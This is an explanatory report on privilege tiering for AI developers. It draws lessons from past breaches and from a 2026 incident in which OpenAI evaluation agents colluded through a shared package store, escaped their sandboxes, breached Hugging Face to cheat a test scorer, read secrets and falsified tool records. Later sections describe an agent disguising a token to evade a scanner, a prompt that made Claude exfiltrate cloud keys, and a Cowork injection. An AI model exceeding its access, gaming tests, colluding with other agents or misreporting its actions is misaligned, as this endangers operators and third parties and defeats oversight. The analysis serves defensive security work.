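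Government mail violated the clean source principle because its security depended on a consumer sign-in system that Microsoft maintained less carefully. Microsoft could have raised the consumer system to the enterprise standard or made enterprise mail reject consumer keys, and it believed it had done the latter. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its monitoring servers accepted any token with the company's signature, including tokens issued to research jobs.

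The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, a month after the first known access, and contacted Microsoft the next day. The department's security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of every message opened for signs of unusual programs reading mailboxes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. But Microsoft provided it only to customers with a premium license, and few if any of the other victims had one. Microsoft could switch the log on for them afterward but could not recover entries it had never collected. Microsoft first dated the access to the Commerce Department's mail to June 21, but later records indicated June 6.

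In the last week of June, Microsoft revoked the key and fixed how its mail service checked tokens. It also replaced its other signing keys, issuing the new ones from the enterprise system. Because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the old key, any later attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders, which helped investigators identify their activity.

### From a test account to executives' mail

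Microsoft's next major intrusion began in late November 2023, when Midnight Blizzard, the company's name for the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds attack, guessed the password of an old test account. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how this gave the group access to corporate email. The account had no second factor and was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users. The intruders tried only a few common passwords on a few accounts and routed the attempts through home internet connections to avoid attention.

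From the test account, they took over an old test application. Cloud applications can have permissions of their own, like service accounts, and this one had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The intruders created new applications and a new user account, which they used to approve the applications' access to that environment. They then used the test application to grant the new applications a role that opens mailboxes. The path was:

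test account → test application → new applications → corporate mailboxes

The test application's most dangerous power was that it could grant permissions to others. An agent that approves access requests has the same power. The guidance doesn't explain why a test application had it. Schneier called the episode "nutty" in *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024).

Microsoft says its current policies would require a second factor on such an account. This would have blocked this entry point, but the application would have kept its power over corporate mail, and anyone who got into the test tenant by another route could have used it. The tier rule goes further by placing any application that can grant access to corporate mail in the control plane, where no account in a test tenant may control it. Microsoft's advice to customers is closer to this rule. It recommends reviewing the privileges of every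 user and application, removing those no longer needed, and limiting each application to the specific mailboxes it requires.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six to seven weeks after it began. The intruders had read the mail of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, at first looking for what the company knew about them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which did not investigate this case, reports that they also got into source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft found the activity in the mail service's audit logs, so the intruders had evidently not erased those records. Microsoft began cutting off their access the day it detected them, and its investigation was still under way two weeks later.

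### Comparing the four intrusions

| | DigiNotar | Maersk | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Outdated web servers | Accounting software update | Stolen signing key, theft unexplained | Test account with a guessable password |
| Less trusted system | Web servers and office network | Office computer | Consumer sign-in system | Test application |
| What it gave control over | Certificate servers, by an unknown last step | Domain controllers | Enterprise mailboxes | Corporate mailboxes |
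| Time to detection | 32 days | Minutes, from the damage itself | About a month | Six to seven weeks |
| Damage | 531 known false certificates | $250–300 million | Mail of 22 organizations and over 500 people | Executives' mail and source code |
| Recovery | None (bankruptcy) | Nine days for the directory | New keys and corrected checks within three weeks | Investigation open after two weeks |
| What survived out of reach | Firewall logs and office records | One disconnected domain controller, some data backups | Mailbox logs, for customers who had paid | Mail audit logs |
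| Rule that would have cut the path | Nothing in the office network controls Secure-net | No workstation controls a domain controller | Enterprise mail accepts only enterprise keys | No test account controls an application with corporate powers |

In the three espionage cases, defenders found the intruders by checking records the intruders had not altered. DigiNotar's staff compared the certificate servers' output with office records, and the State Department and Microsoft used logs from the mail service. Maersk needed a surviving copy of its directory more than logs. An AI developer should prepare for both situations, since an agent might quietly change a monitor or delete the data needed to restore one.

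In the two Microsoft intrusions, the intruders moved from less trusted systems to more trusted ones through a signing key and an application's permissions. Neither intrusion depended on an administrator signing in to the wrong computer, so Windows sign-in restrictions, the most familiar part of tiering, would not have stopped them. Research agents also work mostly through tokens and service accounts, which makes these cases more relevant to AI developers than the older ones. They suggest that the rule against control from below has to cover keys and applications as well as people's accounts.

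Searching a graph of control relations beforehand would probably have found some of these paths. Microsoft's directory recorded the test application's privileges, so a search covering both the test tenant and the corporate environment could have flagged the application. A search could also have found DigiNotar's firewall exceptions and shared domain. The consumer key would have been harder to catch, because Microsoft didn't know that its enterprise mail service accepted consumer keys. A graph based on the intended design would have had no arrow from the key to that service. To find the connection, someone would have had to try a consumer token on the enterprise service.

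Microsoft wrote the tier model and still left both of these paths open. One came from a change made for customers' convenience, and the other ran through an old test system that still had privileges in the corporate environment. An AI developer that creates and abandons experiments every week will probably accumulate old systems with similar privileges.

### Why failures alone cannot measure a defense

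These investigations prove that chains of control exist in real networks and that attackers use them. Like Microsoft's ransomware figures, they can't show how much tiering reduces the risk, because they cover only attacks that succeeded. If an intruder compromises a workstation, finds no administrator's credentials and gives up, the company may never notice, so nobody has a count of the attacks that tiering stopped.

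A made-up example shows how a collection of failures can mislead. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies have no privilege tiers and 100 do, and that attackers take over 5% of each group. Tiers then make no difference, yet 45 of the 50 post-mortems, or 90%, come from companies without them. Now suppose instead that tiers prevent 80% of takeovers. Attackers then take over one of the 100 companies with tiers, and 45 of the 46 post-mortems, or 98%, come from companies without them.

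If someone picked four of these post-mortems at random, the chance that all four companies lacked tiers would be about 66% if tiers were useless and 92% if they were very effective, which is only about 1.4 times as high. The actual evidence is even weaker because these four cases are famous and well documented rather than a random sample, and because the companies don't divide neatly into those with separation and those without. DigiNotar, for example, had many network segments.

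NotPetya could support a better comparison, because the same program hit many companies on the same day. Banks put the number of companies at 7,000. A study comparing how many companies with and without strict separation lost their domain controllers would reveal more than any account of Maersk alone.

Investigators also have to reconstruct causes, often from incomplete records. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got a Microsoft signing key, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) claimed that a crash in 2021 had left the key in a file, and that staff had moved the file from the isolated signing network to a less protected one, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

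This would have been a clear violation of the rule that secrets must not flow to less trusted systems. But Microsoft had found no such file containing the key. It admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the post was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly in March 2024. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still an error of this general kind, but it has no direct evidence for one.

The DigiNotar investigation has gaps for a different reason. Once it was clear that the company's certificates were untrustworthy, the Dutch government cared more about the damage and the culprit than about the intruder's path through the network, so Fox-IT stopped tracing the intruder's steps in detail. That was a sensible priority in an emergency, but the investigation doesn't explain how the intruder entered Secure-net, the step that matters most for tiering.

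Even when investigators know the whole path, cutting it might not have stopped the attack, because a determined intruder looks for another. Almost as soon as Microsoft revoked the stolen key, it saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing to try to get back into the same mailboxes. Revoking the key was still worthwhile, because phishing requires fooling people one by one, whereas the key had opened nearly every mailbox without anyone's help.

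## How OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster in July 2026

On July 19, 2026, AI agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure. About a week earlier, agents in the same series of evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed either attack.

OpenAI was training or testing these agents with reduced safeguards, not using them as research assistants. Most were attempting ExploitGym, a test that requires a model to retrieve a hidden string by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the system prompt that tells OpenAI's commercial coding agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews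 risky commands. Most used an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release.

The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat. According to OpenAI, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The agents' behavior is therefore a poor guide to how often research agents will attack anything. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The lessons about permissions apply better to research agents, because they also install shared packages and run code in containers, and a package store handles a request the same way whatever task the agent is doing. On May 8, before the hacking tests,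 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open, so it attacked the package store to try to get internet access.

### Messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated

Each agent ran in its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended most of the agents to have no contact with one another. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them install these from an internal package store that ran JFrog's Artifactory. Many of the sandboxes used the same credential to access the store.

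On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day, agents began finding such notes and left their own. OpenAI says the agents needed no exploit to do this, because the shared credential already let them write to the store.

OpenAI removed that credential in early July, but agents started putting messages in the names of folders instead. A few days later, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They found that agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to create a folder.

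Giving each agent its own credential would have helped OpenAI see which agent wrote each message and cut off one agent at a time. It would not have isolated the agents, because they would still have shared one store. Isolating them would have required a separate copy of the store for each evaluation, or a store whose contents no agent could affect.

Access gained by one agent soon spread to many through the message board. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others. The graph test has to pool the permissions of all the agents because they can share access in this way.

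Agents also accepted one another's authority. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, recognizing that its task didn't cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Requiring a second agent's approval would have been little use in this group.

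### Administrator access to the package store

The agents' shared credential gave them only ordinary user access to the store. On June 26, they exploited a previously unknown flaw to give that credential administrator rights, without anyone granting a new permission. They created two administrator accounts of their own, and within three days they could run commands on the store itself.

Agents also used the store to reach the internet, first on May 26 and again from July 8. The store had internet access so that it could download packages for the sandboxes, and agents used it to send other requests.

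The sandboxes' own network controls worked at least once. On July 9, an agent took over the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI reports that its outbound controls blocked the attempt, so the agent instead went through the store, a service that had more access than the agents did.

The graph test, run with the extra arrows that allow for unknown flaws, would have shown this indirect route in advance.

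### The credential that opened Hugging Face's clusters

On the internet, agents looked for ways to cheat on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary for agents that already had the right answer.

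The intrusion started on July 11 with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face runs programs called workers to process the datasets that people upload, and agents extracted credentials from these workers and then ran commands on them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder moved from one worker to the machine it ran on, collected more credentials, and entered several clusters over a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on a single worker to administrator or machine-level access across multiple clusters.

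The agent gained much of its access through one credential. Hugging Face's clusters run Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across many machines, and staff reach the clusters through an access-management tool. A compromised worker's account could read the tool's connector credential. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, drawing on Hugging Face's later forensic account, explains that Hugging Face had set up this credential once, shared it across clusters, and tied it to the most powerful group in Kubernetes. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the agent used it to become an administrator of two clusters within one second. OpenAI instead describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged container in another.

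A second agent had much less success with a narrower credential. It took a temporary one belonging to a single worker machine, which let it read information about that machine and its container. Kubernetes blocked it from listing more of the cluster or reading the cluster's secrets. The two agents used different models and may have differed in skill, so their permissions may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a permission limit stopped this agent while others were overrunning the same network.

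The access tool belonged in Tier 0, since it could grant control over whole clusters. The workers belonged in the lowest tier because they opened files from strangers. The path between them was short:

uploaded dataset → worker → connector credential → clusters

Storing the connector credential where no worker could read it would have blocked this path. Giving each cluster its own credential with fewer rights would also have blocked it, although an agent could still have reached one cluster. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* mentions another secret, a single object that held 136 keys.

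Once inside, the agents needed no clever technique for most of the escalation. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* counts twelve steps in Hugging Face's timeline. In ten, the agent read something, and in the other two it used something it had already read to issue itself a token. Delinea sells identity security products, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the steps are in Hugging Face's own account. The agents then copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

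### From the package store to OpenAI's own cluster

While some agents were working on Hugging Face, others were using the package store against OpenAI. On July 9, they made the store keep their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any evaluation that requested the trusted image could then have run theirs instead. They were trying to get the program they had been told to attack to run their image, so that they could control it and pass the test. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the false image. The same substitution would have been far more serious if a monitor's servers had taken their images from that store, which is why Tier 0 gets a separate one.

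On July 13, agents stole the key that the store used to sign administrator tokens. They could then create valid administrator tokens whenever they wanted, as the intruders who had Microsoft's consumer key could create tokens for mailboxes.

Six days later, agents from a different model, in a separate evaluation, found the stolen key. Earlier agents had left it in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in, along with code for forging tokens and what was needed to decrypt the key. The new agents used these to become administrators too. The key kept working until somebody replaced it, so ending the first evaluation could not have prevented this.

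Agents also used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of one of the store's containers and take over the machine it ran on. They then moved through the connected environment and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave in August, and attributes the administrator access to credentials the agents had collected and service accounts with too many permissions.

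During that day's run, agents gained access to several kinds of system that would normally belong in Tier 0:

| What the agents obtained | What they did with it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the secrets management service | Read 956 secrets, including the package store's master keys | Each secret may open another system |
| Sensor credentials for the security monitoring tool | No reported use | They might allow interference with the tool, depending on their permissions |
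| Tokens for cloud identity and access management | Tested what the tokens allowed | An identity service can create or change accounts |
| Tokens for the sandbox environment's build system | Used cloud credentials taken along with them to read the secrets | A build system can alter the software it produces |
| Rights to create cloud network equipment | Opened entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet | Agents could change their own network boundary |

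OpenAI hasn't said what each token allowed its holder to do. A sensor credential, for example, might let its holder switch the sensor off, or might only let the sensor send reports. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reading the 956 secrets more than an hour before they took over the machine running the store's container. Some of the exposure therefore probably came from tokens stored on a less protected machine and didn't require full control of the cluster.

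### What the alerts led to

OpenAI staff noticed parts of this activity well before July 19. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. This did not lead to a wider response, and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the messages were.

On June 26, agents became administrators of the package store. The next day, a security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network for services it could contact. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation, and OpenAI says they linked the scan to agents using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

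The alert had worked, and the responders had correctly identified much of what was happening. OpenAI doesn't explain the responders' advice. One plausible reason is that network scanning is normal in a hacking test, so they took the alert as a sign that the evaluation was working as intended. It would have been more useful to ask whether the agents had reached anything outside the test, such as the store.

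On July 5, after heavy use had crashed the store, a second alert led responders to the agents' administrator account and the programs they had installed. OpenAI took the store offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought up a clean replacement with the known flaw blocked. This removed the agents from one server, but the next group had much the same incentives and used the same shared service. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the new store came online.

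OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected it with a system that uses AI to sort security signals, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts that belonged to the package store. The agents kept going for hours:

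| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Alert on unusual identity activity | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents control the machine beneath a container | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | Agents create an administrator account on the store | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluations | 5 h 34 min |

Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to an intrusion, and it recognized other details. OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were probably the intruders.

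All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Faster paging helps, but on June 27 the right people received the alert and let the evaluation run.

OpenAI also had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this sort of behavior after studying the incident. However, the agents wrote openly about their plans, which would have given a monitor plenty of evidence to detect.

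### Whether the records survived

OpenAI could reconstruct the incident because it still had the agents' transcripts. OpenAI says that in the cases it observed, agents' attempts to manipulate the records of their tool use did not affect the logs that reach its graders and monitors.

In an outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues found small falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though they saw no successful edits to records after the fact. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record, or OpenAI doesn't count small tests of this kind. The investigators found falsified entries that were easy to recognize, but they point out that better forgeries might not have been visible in a transcript at all. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents made mistakes.

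The two accounts support keeping logs out of agents' reach, but protected storage doesn't help when an agent falsifies a record before it is stored. An investigator needs a second source, such as network records, to check the logs against.

The incident was also a mild test of separated oversight, because the agents weren't trying to disable the monitors. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and their tampering was aimed at the automated scorer. The monitoring tool raised its alert on July 19, before agents read its sensor credentials. Nobody knows what would have happened if agents with those credentials had tried to silence the tool, and a security team can't assume that the next group won't try.

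The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster is the part of the incident that matters most to tiering, and it also has the least outside evidence. Wijk and colleagues did not examine it because they had agreed with OpenAI to cover events only up to July 13. The public account comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings.

### OpenAI's changes compared with tier rules

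On July 20, OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to the package store, and it later removed the store from that environment. It initially denied the sandboxes all outbound network access. Its longer-term plan, published in August while it was holding back some training, covers network and sandbox security, monitoring, model training, and incident response. OpenAI doesn't use the term "tiers", but most of its changes correspond to a tier rule.

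| OpenAI's change | Closest tier rule | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Allow outbound connections only to approved destinations, and close indirect routes through shared services | Count chains of access as well as direct links | Who can edit the list of destinations? |
| Stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries | Nothing in a lower tier may control a higher one | Which accounts can still change them? |
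| Run risky code in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster | Keep agents in Tier 2 even if one barrier fails | Do the barriers share administrators or software? |
| Isolate, restrict or replace supporting services | Clean source principle | Do monitors get their own package store? |
| Use OpenAI's models to attack its defenses regularly | Search for paths again after every change | Who can read the results, which amount to a list of attack paths? |
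| Watch identity, network and control-plane activity everywhere, with more sensors and some decoys | None, but it can reveal a broken rule | Who can reach the sensors' credentials? |
| Build tools that halt evaluations by type | Shutdown controls belong in Tier 0 | Do they work if an agent controls the cluster? |
| Monitor the reasoning of models that use tools | Monitors belong in Tier 0 | Can the monitored jobs reach the monitor's accounts? |
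| Train models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions | None, because it changes what agents attempt and leaves their access alone | How well does the training hold up over long tasks? |
| Settle in advance who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart | Authority over shutdown belongs in Tier 0 | Can an agent act through one of those people's accounts? |

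The network changes address the incident most directly. The agents reached the internet through a service that had permission to access it, and OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet through any chain of systems, with a cached service as the only exception. The cached service deserves as much suspicion as the old package store, since many sandboxes may come to share it.

The plan covers credentials less thoroughly, which is surprising given how much damage the agents did with them. OpenAI removed the shared store credential in July, but none of the changes in the plan would give oversight systems their own secrets store or identity service. The 956 secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the security monitoring tool, so research systems and a tool meant to watch them evidently had secrets in the same service. In its lessons from the incident, OpenAI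 warns that models may attack "the control environment itself" and recommends extra controls to prevent this. It may have made such changes without publishing them.

The new rule for responders addresses the mistake of June 27, when the alert was right but the default was to let the evaluation continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Now, if a severe alert from the reasoning monitors pages the staff and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the same rule had applied to the security tool's alert on July 19, and responders had paused the right evaluation, the agents would have lost their access about two hours before they read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

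Thirty minutes is a reasonable time limit for a person to decide whether to stop valuable work. But at Hugging Face, the damage done with the connector credential took only a second, and only permissions can prevent damage that fast.

### A new kind of threat or an ordinary failure

Some people see the incident as the start of a new danger. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known attack that an autonomous agent system designed and carried out, and reports that AI safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) links it to years of warnings from safety researchers.

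The flaws in the package store support this view. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. The agents may not have used all eight, but OpenAI says they found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, which regular patching can't protect a company from.

Others see a familiar kind of security failure, unusual in that AI agents caused it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedy is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of service accounts, and that only the intruder's speed and autonomy are new. Anzenna writes that a competent human tester would have recognized every weakness at Hugging Face, and that the agents' contribution was persistence. Much of what went wrong inside OpenAI also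 supports this view. Many sandboxes shared a credential, service accounts had more power than they needed, a signing key was stored where anyone could read it, and the Linux kernel flaw was already public.

Each side has some interest in its own version. A company looks less careless if its attacker was unprecedented, and companies that sell access controls benefit if better controls are the solution.

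A third group of critics blames OpenAI's training. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that the message board first appeared among models in training, so OpenAI can't attribute it to a hacking test. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this criticism. Agents sometimes earned rewards in training after using tools they weren't meant to have. Both this kind of probing and the more serious unauthorized messages became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI nevertheless describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages that led other agents astray. That label may be fair for the scale of the attack, but it fits the underlying behavior less well, since agents had been leaving each other notes for two months.

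iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in containers, takes a position in between. It is no surprise that weaknesses can be chained together, but it is a surprise that agents are already so good at finding long chains.

This last view fits the evidence best, and it suggests that developers should apply old rules more strictly. Company networks survive their many attack paths partly because human intruders have limited time and patience to look for them. The agents at OpenAI had over a thousand runs going, worked through the weekend, and shared what they found. They could find in days a leftover permission that might have gone unnoticed for years in an ordinary company. Separating systems would have made the flaws in the package store much less useful to the agents, though it would not have fixed them. With no route to the internet and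 no credentials for the cluster nearby, the store would have given agents who took it over control of a supply of software packages and little else.

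## How much access agents have and how much they need

The agents in the July incident were being tested or trained, not doing everyday research. Agents that write code and repair training jobs have different permissions, and developers have published only scattered facts about those permissions.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says that a year earlier the company's engineers would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and they say it has made Anthropic's developers more productive. They think failures are becoming less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing as access expands.

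Anthropic doesn't say which services an agent can take down, and the effect on oversight depends on which ones they are. Crashing a dashboard of training results might waste a few hours of someone's time, but an agent that can crash the log storage is in Tier 0.

### What developers say about their own agents

Anthropic also considers it unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the permissions of the person using it, and suspects the answer will be a mixture. In Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine. The agent gets a limited token for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own access. Cowork is a product for customers, though, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its research agents work the same way.

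The best evidence from OpenAI is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model got around its restrictions several times, so OpenAI paused access to it and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations to see what the new safeguards would catch.

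The safeguards missed a few actions, all of which OpenAI rated low severity. In one case, the agent noticed that something it had been using was gone and started signing in to other containers in its owner's part of the cluster. It also tried and failed to sign in to other employees' containers. OpenAI says the agent had no good reason to do any of this. The agent evidently had more access than its task required, but something kept it out of the other employees' containers even though the monitor missed the attempt.

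In another case, the agent's commands kept hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect. If a monitoring program had been running there under the same account, the command could have stopped it too, without the agent intending to escape supervision.

An earlier incident shows why a credential's permissions matter more than a filter that detects it. An agent tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its request for containing an access token, so the agent split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them at runtime. Disguising the token would not have helped if it had lacked permission to read the private solutions.

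OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are tightening access to model weights. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the July incident, and in August 2026 it promised further controls on access to weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing (always-on) access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify one another's identity, and retired some shared services. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

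Anthropic reviews much of its agents' work after the fact, and by the end of August it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi's commentary on the company's August risk report, lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Anthropic says its most autonomous internal agents now run either in a sandbox or under a classifier, a model that screens their actions.

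| Date (2026) | Statement | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic: agents routinely have enough access to take down an internal service | Whether any of those services oversee agents |
| May | Anthropic: whether agents should have their own identities is an open question | Which accounts its research agents use now |
| July 20 | OpenAI: a new monitor can pause long-running agents | Which accounts can change or stop the monitor |
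| August 31 | Anthropic: fewer accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights | How many still do, and how many of those belong to agents |
| August 31 | Anthropic: after-the-fact monitoring covers most other internal agent use | Which uses it doesn't cover |

The main question for tiering is whether any chain of access leads from an agent to the systems that supervise it, and none of these statements answers that question.

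### An agent that sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts

In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher playing an attacker emailed an employee and asked them to run a prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud keys, encode the contents, and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic tried it 25 times, Claude sent out the keys 24 times.

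The figure comes from one well-made prompt, used after a person had already fallen for the email, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general. The exercise is useful because it shows why Claude went along with the attack. A model can learn to distrust instructions it finds in a web page or a bug report, but these came from the user, whom Claude is supposed to obey. Anthropic's defenses inside the model mostly look for actions that depart from what the user wants. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

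Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. An agent that can't open the key file can't send the keys to the attacker. If the network blocks connections to unknown addresses, the agent can't send them even if it has read them.

Keeping the file out of reach is the safer choice, because network filters have gaps. Cowork had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers, since it can't work without them. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions along with the attacker's own Anthropic key. Claude would then upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the filter would allow it because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a checkpoint that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now thinks of an approved address as permission to use every function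 available there. Agents at OpenAI similarly reached the internet through a package store they had permission to use.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up. Anyone who can post in Slack channels that these agents read can therefore put text in front of agents that may have far more access than the person posting.

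### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They got in through flaws in business software made by other companies, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages among the exposed data. Anthropic says the agents did not access source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

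Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether it was legitimate. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral says it followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic also says its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion appears, since a dramatic account brings Cathedral publicity and reflects badly on Anthropic.

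Separation may have protected the weights and source code, but the intrusion tested that boundary only if Cathedral's agents tried to cross it, and the published accounts don't establish that they did. The term "IT systems" is also vague. It could mean a queue of helpdesk requests or the tools that reset employees' passwords. Those tools belong in Tier 0 if the employees administer the monitors.

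Cathedral's agents came from outside, so the intrusion is not evidence about the permissions of Anthropic's own agents. It does show that the map should include a developer's ordinary business software. Even when staff sign in to the sales system and the research cluster through the same identity service, a flaw in the sales software matters for research only if it gives an intruder some control over that service or a credential that also works on the cluster. A search for attack paths can check for both.

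### As much access as staff, in the numbers of customers

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued that research agents will be unusually hard to restrict because they combine the difficulties of two familiar security problems.

A company protects itself from its customers mostly with fixed, automatic limits. Nothing a person types into a Facebook post should let them read a stranger's private messages, and no program run on a computer rented from Amazon should be able to open another customer's files. A company has too many customers for staff to review what each one does, but customers need only a few kinds of access, so engineers can design limits that hold no matter what a customer tries.

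Engineers at the same company need much broader access. They change the code that enforces the limits, and some can sign in to machines that hold customers' data. The company relies on other people to check their work, through code review and multi-party authorization. This is feasible because it has far fewer engineers than customers. An engineer also gets few chances to test the company's defenses, since being caught once may lead to dismissal or arrest.

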